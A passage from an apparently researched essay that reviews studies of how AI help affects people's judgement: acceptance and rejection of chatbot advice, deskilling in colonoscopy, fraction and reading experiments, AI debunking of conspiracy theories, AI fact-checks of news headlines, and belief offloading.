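These rates still combine people who changed their minds with people who agreed with the chatbot from the start. In a stricter test, people answer once before seeing the advice and again afterwards. Researchers can then count how often people who were wrong switch to correct advice, and how often people who were right keep their answer when the advice is wrong. These are the only cases in which the person's first answer and the advice differ and one of them is right. But having to answer first may itself make people think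 harder, so the test may overstate how well they would otherwise judge the advice.

Both kinds of test need an answer key, so neither can cover questions of value.

Much of the evidence from outside the laboratory is self-reported. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, surveyed 319 knowledge workers (people who work mainly with information) about 936 occasions on which they had used generative AI in their jobs. Those who were more confident in the AI's ability to do a task reported less critical thinking, while those more confident in their own ability reported more.

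This fits the attention account, but it doesn't show that confidence in AI makes people think less. People may be confident in the AI when a task is easy, and an easy task needs less thought. The survey also didn't measure the quality of the work, so less critical thinking could mean either carelessness or a sensible saving of effort.

Self-reports are especially weak evidence here, because people who have stopped checking have trouble noticing what they missed. The pilots who shut down the engine sincerely described a careful rule that they had just broken. A worker who remembers checking an AI's draft may have read every line or only glanced at it. Still, unlike the puzzles about biscuits, the survey covers real tasks that people chose to do, and it gives some idea of when people think they are being careful.

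### Rejecting good advice

People also ignore machines that are right. Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* calls relying too much on automation "misuse" and neglecting helpful automation "disuse". It would have been disuse if the chatbot had given the resident the correct figure from the police log and the resident had dismissed it because "these things make everything up".

Disuse can greatly reduce people's accuracy when the system is good. If the chatbot in the first experiment had been right 90 per cent of the time, people using it as the participants did would have scored about 67 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for people who always followed it. Most of the difference would have come from questions the first group answered without consulting it.

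One cause of disuse is algorithm aversion. Shaw and Nave cite Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), who found that people often avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when they would do better to use it. They also cite Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), who found that people preferred an algorithm's judgement to a person's on structured tasks, a tendency called "algorithm appreciation".

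The two findings may be compatible, because people could prefer an algorithm until they see it fail. If so, that preference may last when errors go unnoticed, as many errors in a chatbot's summaries do. But in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, feedback after every question gave people many chances to see the chatbot fail. When they consulted it, they still accepted slightly more of its correct answers than the control group did, so seeing errors doesn't always make people reject good advice, at least when they are paid to answer correctly.

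### When a person and an AI do better together

If people accepted all the good advice and rejected all the bad, a person and an AI together would beat either one alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) looked for this result, which they call "synergy", in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of earlier studies). They also looked at "augmentation", which requires only that the pair beat the person alone. According to the abstract reproduced by The Living Library, they analysed 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023.

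On average, the human-AI pairs showed no synergy. They usually did better than people working alone but worse than the better of the two partners. Martech Zone, a marketing publication, reports the shortfall as a Hedges' *g* of 0.23, or a little under a quarter of a standard deviation. It also wrongly says that the pairs did worse than "either working alone". If a person scores 70 alone, the AI scores 90 and the pair scores 80, the pair has done worse than the AI but better than the person.

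How well people and AI did together depended largely on which was better at the task alone. According to MIT Sloan's account of the research, pairs had the best prospects on tasks where people did better than the AI. When the AI is better, giving people the final say makes the results worse, according to Clark (2024) in *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*. One of the tasks was spotting fake reviews, where the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time.

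A plausible reason is that the person usually settles any disagreement with the AI, and the less she knows compared with it, the more often she will settle it wrongly.

The type of task also mattered. An MIT Sloan (2024) press release reports that pairs of people and AI systems often fell short when making decisions but showed promise on creative work. Perhaps this is because a person can keep part of a draft and rewrite the rest, but in a yes-or-no decision can only choose whose answer to take. Judging whether a speed limit worked is closer to a decision, although writing a fair summary of the evidence involves both deciding and creating.

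The experiments predate most current systems. Their result suggests that as AI outperforms people at more tasks, giving a person the final say will lower accuracy more often, unless people also get better at knowing when to intervene. Newer experiments would have to test this extrapolation. If a human arbitrator reviews the AI arbitrator's drafts, and those drafts are usually better than her own first attempts, her changes could make awards less accurate on average, even though some correct serious errors.

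That means her review will improve accuracy only if she has information the system lacks or can see where it tends to fail. Accuracy alone doesn't settle whether she should keep the final say, since the parties may want someone who can be held accountable for the decision.

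## How unaided skill declines with AI use

An arbitrator who reviews AI-written awards won't recognise a badly decided case unless she knows how to decide one herself. She learned that by deciding cases, and she gets less practice if the system writes every first draft.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers may automate a process because they consider the human operator unreliable, but they leave her the tasks they can't work out how to automate. Usually she has to watch the machine and take over when something goes wrong.

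An operator who takes over from an automated system needs skills that her job no longer exercises. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting with a few adjustments, and the output settles quickly, while a beginner repeatedly overshoots and corrects. Manual skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may have become a beginner again. She also takes over when the process is going wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

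Bainbridge thinks mental skills suffer too. People retrieve knowledge more easily if they use it often, and they learn how a process behaves only by acting on it and seeing what happens. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Following a computer's advice doesn't help much either, because it gives the operator no practice in being "intelligent".

Even a skilled operator may lack an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge notes that manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who suddenly takes over from a machine has no time to do this.

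The same could happen to the town's traffic engineer. Suppose he used to read 40 policy evaluations a year, and a chatbot now handles the 36 routine ones. He still reads the four strangest, such as one where the police changed how they recorded collisions. He gets a tenth of the practice and no longer sees the routine evaluations he learned from, which showed him what a normal one looks like.

Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely have to step in. She also worried that the automated plants of her day relied on former manual operators, whose skills later generations would lack. Her paper is mainly an argument and doesn't measure how fast skills fade. A chemical plant also differs in many ways from an office where people use a chatbot.

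### Losing a skill, never acquiring it, and ceasing to try

People often use "deskilling" for any poor performance without AI, but the causes can differ. The engineer may have lost an ability he once had. A graduate who joined the council after the chatbot arrived may never have acquired it. A third colleague may still be able to read a forty-page report but, after a year of instant summaries, stop after a few pages.

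A single test score can't show whether someone has lost a skill, never acquired it, or stopped trying. To show that someone has lost a skill, researchers need to test the same person before and after a period of AI use. To show that AI stops people acquiring one, they need to compare beginners who learned with AI to those who learned without it. To show that people have stopped trying, they need to record whether people attempted the task.

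The cause of the decline also affects how easily it can be reversed. The colleague who gives up on page five might finish the report tomorrow if his job depended on it. The engineer would probably need some practice, and the graduate would have to learn the skill from the beginning.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates tend to get fewer cancers later.

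*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced an AI tool in late 2021. The tool marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen. After it arrived, the date of an examination determined whether it was on, so doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

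Before the tool arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards they found adenomas in 145 of 648, or 22.4 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

This study is a before-and-after comparison. All 19 doctors got used to AI, and no similar group worked without it over the same winter, so nobody knows how much the rate would have fallen anyway. The random element in the schedule does not solve this problem, because it only determined which examinations used AI.

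Other things also changed that winter. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have rushed more, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting each bowel, which would have helped show whether they were rushing. They also didn't know why 37 per cent of the patients had come for a colonoscopy.

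A change in patients would have to be large to explain the whole fall in adenoma detection. If the doctors were as good as ever and half of the later patients were new arrivals from the waiting list, only 16.4 per cent of the new arrivals could have had a detectable adenoma for the overall rate to drop to 22.4 per cent. That is close to the study's 14.8 per cent rate for patients under 60, but the median age fell only from 62 to 59. Different patients, heavier workloads and chance could still together explain the fall.

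Chance may have raised some of the earlier adenoma detection rates. The centres with the highest rates at the start had the largest falls, which often happens when a high rate is partly luck. The rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent for the five women doctors and from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent for the 14 men. The women's rate may have been unusually high that autumn by chance, or the doctors who had been best at spotting adenomas may have had the most skill to lose.

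Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations with AI, more than in examinations without it during the same months but no more than the 28.4 per cent before the tool arrived. If the tool helped and the doctors had become worse only when it was off, the rate with AI should have been above 28.4 per cent. Either adenomas had become harder to find for some other reason, or the doctors were less attentive even with the tool on.

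Budzyń and colleagues argue that if doctors in earlier trials of such tools also became worse on the days without AI, the tools would have looked more helpful than they were.

In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, questioned whether doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months. He suggested that they might have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues similarly assume that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused without it. If so, these doctors could still recognise an adenoma but were looking less carefully, which could harm patients just as much.

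van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study, prefer the term "skill reallocation". A doctor with a reliable tool may spend less effort scanning for growths and more on exposing the whole lining of the bowel. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is missing or wrong. They also claim that the Polish study shows reallocation happening, but it did not measure where doctors directed their attention. In a reply printed after the letter, Budzyń and two co-authors describe their study as "hypothesis-generating" and call for trials to find out whether the effect is genuine.

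### Later colonoscopy studies

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. (Mori also worked on the Polish study.) Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

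| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better with AI. After they lost access to it, they did about as well as they had at the start, once the researchers adjusted for differences between individual doctors. The experienced doctors' rate hardly changed.

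The Norwegian result doesn't rule out a loss of unaided skill. Among experienced doctors there, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI phase were 0.93 times the original odds (95 per cent interval 0.76 to 1.12). For adenomas in Poland, the ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). A loss as large as the main Polish estimate therefore looks unlikely in Norway, but a smaller loss would fit both studies.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors in their study had stopped. The harm may therefore fade once people no longer have the tool. It is also possible that the experienced Norwegian doctors never relied on AI much, since it didn't improve their results.

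The order of the phases was fixed, so this trial has some of the same weaknesses as a before-and-after study. The less experienced doctors did their final examinations an average of about 17 months after their first, and ordinary learning in that time could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase.

A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in doctors' performance without AI. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about that study, accepts that deskilling may be less of a problem with continuous use, but notes that doctors found larger adenomas and invasive cancers more often in the examinations without AI. The letter suggests that the tool may distract doctors with trivial growths. If that is right, a doctor's overall detection rate could stay high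 while she misses more of the serious growths.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, another review, describes the research on colonoscopy as inconsistent. That seems fair, since the one worrying result is ambiguous and later studies did not repeat it.

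### Fractions and reading without the chatbot

Randomly assigning people to use AI or not avoids the problem of changing patients and seasons. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, did this in three online experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. (They are a different team from the one behind ConflictScore.)

In the first experiment, 354 people received 15 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. For the first 12, the AI group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had already given the model each problem and solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

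On the last three problems, the AI group solved 57 per cent and the control group solved 74 per cent. The AI group also skipped more of them, 20 per cent compared with 11 per cent.

Some of this gap probably came from how the researchers excluded participants. To leave out people who couldn't do basic fractions, they dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. But people in the AI group could pass by copying the chatbot's answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only six of the 191 in the AI group.

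If 26 per cent of each group couldn't do fractions (the share excluded from the control group), about 44 such people would remain among the 185 counted in the AI group. Even if the chatbot had done no harm, the AI group would have scored about 57 per cent if these 44 solved almost none of the last three problems, and about 64 per cent if they solved 30 per cent of them. In the second case, selection would account for roughly 10 of the 17 points.

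The second experiment fixed this problem. All 667 participants did three easy problems before the chatbot appeared, and the researchers dropped those who solved none of them or failed an attention check. This removed about 12 per cent of the AI group and 13 per cent of the control group. The control group also had a sidebar, which showed worked solutions they had already seen, and they lost it when the AI group lost the chatbot. The AI group solved 71 per cent of the final problems and the control group 77 per cent. This six-point gap was smaller than the one in the first experiment, but chance would not readily explain it.

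The third experiment used reading comprehension questions from practice materials for the SAT, an American university entrance test. Its 201 participants answered five questions with or without AI and then three more alone.

| Experiment | Group | Solved | Skipped | Solved, of those not skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, fractions | AI | 57% | 20% | 71% |
| First, fractions | Control | 74% | 11% | 83% |
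| Second, fractions | AI | 71% | 10% | 79% |
| Second, fractions | Control | 77% | 7% | 83% |
| Third, reading | AI | 76% | 8% | 83% |
| Third, reading | Control | 89% | 1% | 90% |

The last column is a rough calculation from the other two. It suggests that giving up doesn't fully explain the AI group's worse results, because they also did worse on the questions they attempted.

The evidence that AI makes people give up is weaker than the evidence that it lowers their scores. In the second experiment, which had the fairer comparison on fractions, the difference in skipping could easily be chance (*p* = 0.24). The difference in the reading experiment was statistically significant, but the researchers also counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip. Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a measure of persistence that doesn't depend on ability, but people who can't solve a problem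 have more reason to skip it. Participants also received fixed pay, so skipping didn't reduce what they earned.

Liu and colleagues then asked the AI group in the second experiment how they had used the chatbot. The 61 per cent who said they mainly got answers from it solved 65 per cent of the final problems. The 27 per cent who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76 per cent, about the same as the control group.

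These results don't establish that asking for hints protects people, because participants chose how to use the chatbot. Those who asked for hints may have been more interested in fractions to begin with. Such differences can matter a lot. People who said they hadn't used the chatbot at all solved 89 per cent of the final problems, 12 percentage points more than the control group. Both groups had worked without AI help, so the chatbot can hardly have caused the gap. The groups had similar scores on three easy problems at the start, but so short and easy a test can't reveal much about differences in skill or motivation.

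The experiments also can't show that anyone lost a skill. The control group had just done 11 or 12 fraction problems by themselves, while many people in the AI group had copied answers. The gap on the final problems may therefore come from practice the AI group missed. Most participants presumably learned fractions years ago, and 15 minutes with a chatbot is unlikely to have erased that knowledge.

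### Students and software engineers

Missing practice matters more when someone is first learning a skill. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a randomised experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Some practised as usual, some had a chatbot that would give them answers, and some had an AI tutor designed to make them work on the problem themselves.

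During practice, students using the plain chatbot scored 48 per cent higher than the control group, and those using the guided tutor scored 127 per cent higher. The students then took an exam without AI. Those who had practised with the plain chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than the control group, equivalent to getting about 50 marks instead of 60.

The students with the guided tutor did about as well in the exam as those who had never had AI. The tutor seems to have avoided the harm, but although students did far better in practice with it, they showed no measurable gain in what they could do alone. A school that looked only at practice scores would have concluded that both tools worked very well.

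Shen and Tamkin (2026) found a similar gap among professionals. In their trial, 52 software engineers used a programming library that was new to them. Those with AI help averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those without it. Liu and colleagues list this trial among the studies limited by small samples. If the groups were equal in size and scores had a standard deviation of about 20 points, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 17-point gap would run from about 6 to 28 points. The trial is therefore better evidence that AI help reduced learning than of the size of the reduction.

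The students and engineers in the two studies appear to have learned less than they would have without AI. Neither study shows that they lost knowledge they already had. An engineer might reasonably accept learning less about a library he will use only once, but it matters more for a student who has an exam on the material.

### Novices who kept what they learned

People can also learn lasting skills from AI help. Tsipursky describes a study of 5,172 customer support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during live conversations. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 per cent more issues per hour on average, and newer and less skilled agents gained the most. When the assistant was temporarily unavailable, agents who had been using it kept part of their improvement.

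The study covered one kind of work at one company, and the outages were not a planned experiment. But the agents were doing their real jobs, and the result is the opposite of what one would expect if AI help always made people worse at working without it.

A little evidence of the same kind comes from medicine. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with AI did better colonoscopies afterwards than doctors who trained conventionally. But the study included only six doctors and used existing records, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

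Tsipursky suggests that feedback may explain why the support agents learned and the students with the plain chatbot did not. An agent could edit a suggested reply, see how the customer reacted and try again with the next customer. A student who copied a solution skipped the work the exercise was meant to give her. Tsipursky presents this as a hypothesis, because the studies did not directly compare these ways of using AI. It fits Bainbridge's view that people build knowledge by using it and seeing the results.

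Another argument against a broad decline is that core reasoning abilities are hard to change. Practising one kind of puzzle tends to make people better at that puzzle and not much else, so giving up one task should mostly affect that task. The traffic engineer might become slow at reading policy evaluations but still spot a bad argument as quickly as ever. None of the experiments above measured general reasoning, so they are not evidence that it declined. Tsipursky makes a related point in reply to the professor Hyoungbin Park, who fears that handing thinking over to AI could weaken people's moral reasoning. Tsipursky argues that scientists don't know enough about how children learn to show that AI causes lasting harm.

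This argument is more convincing for adults than for children, who are still developing these abilities. It also offers limited reassurance to the council, which needs someone who can read an evaluation and notice a missing comparison. An engineer with excellent general reasoning may still miss it if he has forgotten what to look for or no longer opens the report.

### From minutes to years

Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after 10 to 15 minutes with a chatbot, so nobody knows whether the six-point gap on fractions would have lasted until the next morning. It might disappear overnight, settle at a small permanent loss or build up slowly over years. It can't grow by six points with every session, because people who started at 77 per cent would be unable to solve any fractions after 13 sessions.

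Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why the decline might build up. People may get used to instant answers, start to find ordinary work slow, and ask for help even more often. People who never struggle with a problem alone may also not find out what they are capable of. Both ideas are plausible, but the experiments tested neither.

A better test would assign people to use AI or do without it for several months, then give everyone a task without AI after a delay of days or weeks. Paying some of them for correct answers would help distinguish lost ability from reduced effort. Letting them practise again would show how quickly the skill came back. But it would be hard to find people willing to avoid AI for that long, and even harder to verify that they had avoided it.

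Budzyń and colleagues propose randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work for one period with AI and another without it, in random order. This design would account for changes in patients and workloads better than their own study did. But a lasting loss of skill would complicate the results, because doctors who started with AI would carry the loss into their period without it.

Even a good trial with experienced doctors would not test Bainbridge's worry about later generations. The Polish doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience, so most had learned to find adenomas long before the tool arrived. Researchers would have to follow trainees for years to learn what happens to doctors who have never worked without AI, and the tools would probably change several times before the study ended.

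## What AI help does to people's judgement of disputed claims

A chatbot can correct someone's false belief without improving their discernment, which is their ability to judge whether the next claim they meet is true or false.

Researchers usually measure discernment as the share of true claims a person believes minus the share of false claims she believes. Someone who believes 8 of 10 true headlines and 5 of 10 false ones scores 30 percentage points. If a chatbot makes her suspicious of everything, she may believe only 6 of the true headlines and 3 of the false ones. She believes fewer falsehoods, but her score is still 30. If the chatbot instead corrects her about one false headline, her score rises to 40, but it may return to 30 when she judges twenty new headlines by herself.

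### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The best-known evidence on whether AI can correct false beliefs is Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). The researchers asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons in a short conversation, while a control group talked to the AI about something else. The conversations reduced belief in the theory by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2 per cent of the AI's checked claims as true, 0.8 per cent as misleading and none as false.

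In 2026 the journal Science published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, which explained that the study's analysis had applied the screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The researchers had reported these problems themselves. In September 2026 they posted a corrected dataset, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, which lowers the number of believers included in the main analyses from 2,190 to 2,044. The average reduction in belief is still about 20 per cent. The two-month follow-up covers only the first of the two experiments.

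Other experiments support the finding. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced it in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, extended it to antisemitic conspiracy theories, though that team included the three original researchers.

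### Why the conversations work

People might change their minds because they regard the AI as an authority, because it is patient and polite, or because it gives them facts they hadn't seen. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tried to separate these explanations by changing one feature of the conversation at a time. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The first experiment used GPT-4 with 1,290 people, and the second used GPT-5.2 with 903.

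| Experiment | Version | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| First | Standard conversation | 10.9 |
| First | AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| First | AI told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| First | Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| First | Participants warned that the AI would try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| First | AI told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |
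| Second | Standard conversation | 14.6 |
| Second | One tailored message, no conversation | 11.8 |
| Second | Conversation about an unrelated topic | 1.4 |

In the first experiment, only the version without facts did clearly worse than the standard conversation. The other versions may still differ slightly from the standard one, because the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points.

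The result is evidence against simple deference. The AI without facts still told people that their theory was false, so if they had simply deferred to it, that version should have worked nearly as well as the others. Across three experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their minds more, but even those with well below average trust moved about 11 points more than the control group.

People may still have deferred to the AI about the facts. A participant who reads that a suspicious photograph dates from a different year usually can't confirm this during the conversation, and an invented date might have persuaded her just as well. Welingelichte Kringen's *ChatGPT heeft verrassend veel invloed op je overtuigingen*, a Dutch article for general readers, says that researchers have also adapted chatbots to talk people into conspiracy theories, with some success. The article gives no figures,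 so this is weak evidence, but the result is what one would expect if people respond to facts they can't check.

In the second experiment, average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9, so the typical participant still leaned towards the theory. Of those who started above the midpoint of the scale, 23 per cent ended below it, compared with 1.5 per cent of the control group. Costello and colleagues took the second rating immediately after the conversation, so these newer experiments don't show how long the change lasts.

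None of this measures discernment. The closest evidence is a 2024 finding that talking about one conspiracy theory also slightly reduced belief in unrelated ones. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes newer research suggesting that one conversation could make people less susceptible to theories about future events. Participants may have learned to ask better questions about evidence, or become more doubtful about conspiracies in general. To distinguish the two, a test would have to include real conspiracies.

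### AI fact-checks on headlines

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) measured discernment directly in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*. They showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants saw only the headlines, some also saw a ChatGPT 3.5 fact-check under each one, some could choose whether to open that fact-check, and some saw fact-checks written by people. The researchers asked half the participants whether they believed the headlines and the other half whether they would share them.

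Among participants who judged whether the headlines were accurate, fact-checks by people raised discernment by 18 percentage points. ChatGPT's did not help, as discernment was 4.5 points lower than in the control group when participants had to see them and 0.3 points lower when participants could choose whether to see them, though both differences could be due to chance.

ChatGPT's verdicts help explain why. It labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines false and the other two uncertain. But it labelled only 3 of the 20 true headlines true, with 4 labelled false and 13 uncertain. The human fact-checks had worked mainly by increasing belief in true headlines, which ChatGPT rarely confirmed.

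ChatGPT's mistakes also misled people. Among participants who had to see its verdicts, belief in the four true headlines it called false was 12.75 points lower than in the control group. Belief in the two false headlines it was unsure about was 9.1 points higher.

There are two possible reasons why ChatGPT's uncertain verdicts led people to believe false headlines. People may have noticed that its uncertainty was a fairly good sign of truth in this experiment, since 13 of the 15 headlines it was unsure about were true. Someone who relied on this pattern would have judged most of those headlines better but still got the two false ones wrong. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT often began such answers with "It is possible that", which people may have taken as mild support.

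People who chose to open ChatGPT's verdicts on headlines were more likely to believe the false ones, even when ChatGPT correctly called them false. They may have opened verdicts mainly on stories they already found plausible, so this doesn't show that the verdicts misled them.

DeVerna and colleagues' experiment used ChatGPT 3.5, which is long out of date. Chatbots that search the web now answer most questions about the news correctly, so the experiment tells us little about how often a current system misleads people. It does show how a wrong or hesitant verdict can affect people's judgement.

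Current systems can still be unreliable on harder material. HealthDay's *AI Gets a 'D' When Judging Scientific, Medical Claims* (2026) reports a test in which ChatGPT judged more than 700 research claims and was right about 80 per cent of the time. The researchers asked about each claim ten times in identical words, and for several claims ChatGPT answered "true" five times and "false" five times.

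### A month of checking news with an AI

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) examines whether people who check news with an AI learn to check it themselves. The final sample was 67 adults from the United States and Britain, who each did 40-minute sessions at the start, after two weeks and after four weeks.

In each session, participants first judged four news items by themselves. Each item was a headline with an image, and two of the four were AI-generated fakes. Participants then discussed the same items with GPT-4o, which could search the web, and judged them again. Finally, they judged four new items without the AI.

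The conversations raised accuracy by an average of 21.3 points on the items discussed. But when people judged new items alone at the end of each session, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Accuracy on fake news fell significantly, by about 13 points every two weeks, while accuracy on real news hardly changed.

The two results are compatible because they measure different things. The 21-point gain came from asking people about an item again after a chatbot had argued for the right answer, so it measures how much the chatbot corrected them on that item. The 15-point fall was in discernment on items they had not discussed with the chatbot.

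It is much less clear that the AI caused the fall. The study had no group that did the same sessions without AI, which Rani and colleagues acknowledge. People may have grown bored by the third session. The new items always came last, after a long conversation about each of the four earlier ones, so tiredness would affect judgements of the new items most. And with only 49 items spread over three sessions, the fakes in week 4 may have been harder to spot.

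The judgements people made at the start of each session provide a partial check for a lasting loss of skill, because the participants were fresh and hadn't talked to the AI for two weeks. Accuracy on those items was 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, which could be chance (*p* = .127). The 95 per cent interval runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7, so the study neither establishes nor rules out a lasting loss.

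Rani and colleagues suggest that people became dependent on the AI or mentally tired during each session and partly recovered between sessions. That would explain why accuracy fell further at the end of sessions than at the start. But the two falls differ by only 8.5 points, and each has a standard error of about 4.3 points. If the errors are independent, the 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about −3.5 to 20.5 points. Because this interval includes zero, the extra fall after using the AI could be due to chance.

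People's ability to tell real items from fakes seems to have declined in these tests, whether because of the AI, tiredness or harder fakes. If they had just got lazy and called more things real, they would have missed more fakes but also got more of the real items right, and they did not. The randomised fraction and reading experiments, which did have control groups, also found that people performed worse just after losing an AI, so the AI plausibly had some effect here.

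Rani and colleagues recruited 105 people, but 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded another 10 for failing attention checks. These losses can't easily explain the fall, because the analysis compares the remaining participants with themselves. But people who complete three sessions and pass the attention checks may not be typical of those who check news with a chatbot.

The researchers also dropped six of their original 55 news items because the chatbot misjudged them, so the 21-point gain shows what a chatbot can do when it has the right answer. Participants who were wrong at first changed their answer in 81 per cent of conversations, but the study doesn't show how often a mistaken chatbot would have talked participants out of a correct answer. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people followed most of the wrong answers they received.

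Real chatbots make such mistakes. HealthDay's *Chatbots Do Not Perform Well for Misinformation-Prone Health Topics* (2026) describes an audit in which experts found problems in 49.6 per cent of the answers from five chatbots. The researchers chose topics that attract misinformation and tested versions from February 2025, so the share may be lower for ordinary questions or for today's systems.

Participants' own impressions were a poor guide to their skill. Rani and colleagues classed 18 of the 67 participants as sceptical at first but later trusting of the AI. One of them complained in week 0 that it didn't cite sources, but in week 4 credited it with teaching them to cross-check stories. Over the same period, participants as a whole got worse at spotting new fakes without the AI. The groupings are loose, though, as the paper uses one participant as an example of both growing sceptical of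 the AI and becoming dependent on it.

In an exploratory analysis, another language model labelled the conversations by the chatbot's strategy. Participants whose chatbot asked guiding questions, such as "What details can you verify?", tended to do better afterwards on new fakes (*r* = 0.29, *p* = .047). But the researchers examined about twenty strategies, and chance alone would produce about one result this strong. Guiding questions also correlated more strongly (0.46) with how well people did before talking to the AI. The researchers suggest that earlier questions may have taught people something, but the chatbot may instead have asked more questions of people who already reasoned well.

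### When someone hands over a belief

A person may depend on an AI for a belief long after the conversation ends. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) sets out three conditions for belief offloading.

**Dependence** means that the person holds the belief at least partly because of what the AI told her. The resident meets this condition if she had no firm view of the speed limit until the chatbot said it had worked. She can meet it even if she feels she made up her own mind. She doesn't meet it if she was already convinced by the council's report and only wanted the chatbot to find the figure again.

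**Commitment** means that she reasons from the belief or acts on it, as she does when she repeats the figure at the public meeting. If she had read the answer and thought no more about it, she would have been exposed to the claim without committing to it.

**Persistence** means that she keeps relying on the belief over time and in new situations. If the council proposes the same limit for another part of town six months later, and she signs a petition for it because "we know it works here", she then meets all three conditions.

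On the night of the meeting, she satisfies only the first two conditions. The paper's formal definition requires all three, but the paper later says that offloading may happen earlier and that persistence marks the point where it becomes stable. Under the formal definition, nobody can tell that evening whether she has offloaded the belief, but under the looser later account she already has.

Guingrich and colleagues distinguish offloading from delegation, in which the person hands over the research but keeps the decision. The resident would be delegating if she asked the chatbot for the best arguments on both sides and then decided which were stronger. In practice the two can be hard to tell apart, because whoever chooses the arguments also influences the decision.

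The three conditions don't separate good cases from bad ones. Someone who gave up a conspiracy theory after talking to an AI, changed her plans as a result and still doubted the theory two months later would meet all three, even though she may have been persuaded by accurate evidence that she understood. Guingrich and colleagues come closer to the real worry with their example of a person who endorses a claim mainly because an AI endorsed it, or keeps believing it because the AI keeps affirming it.

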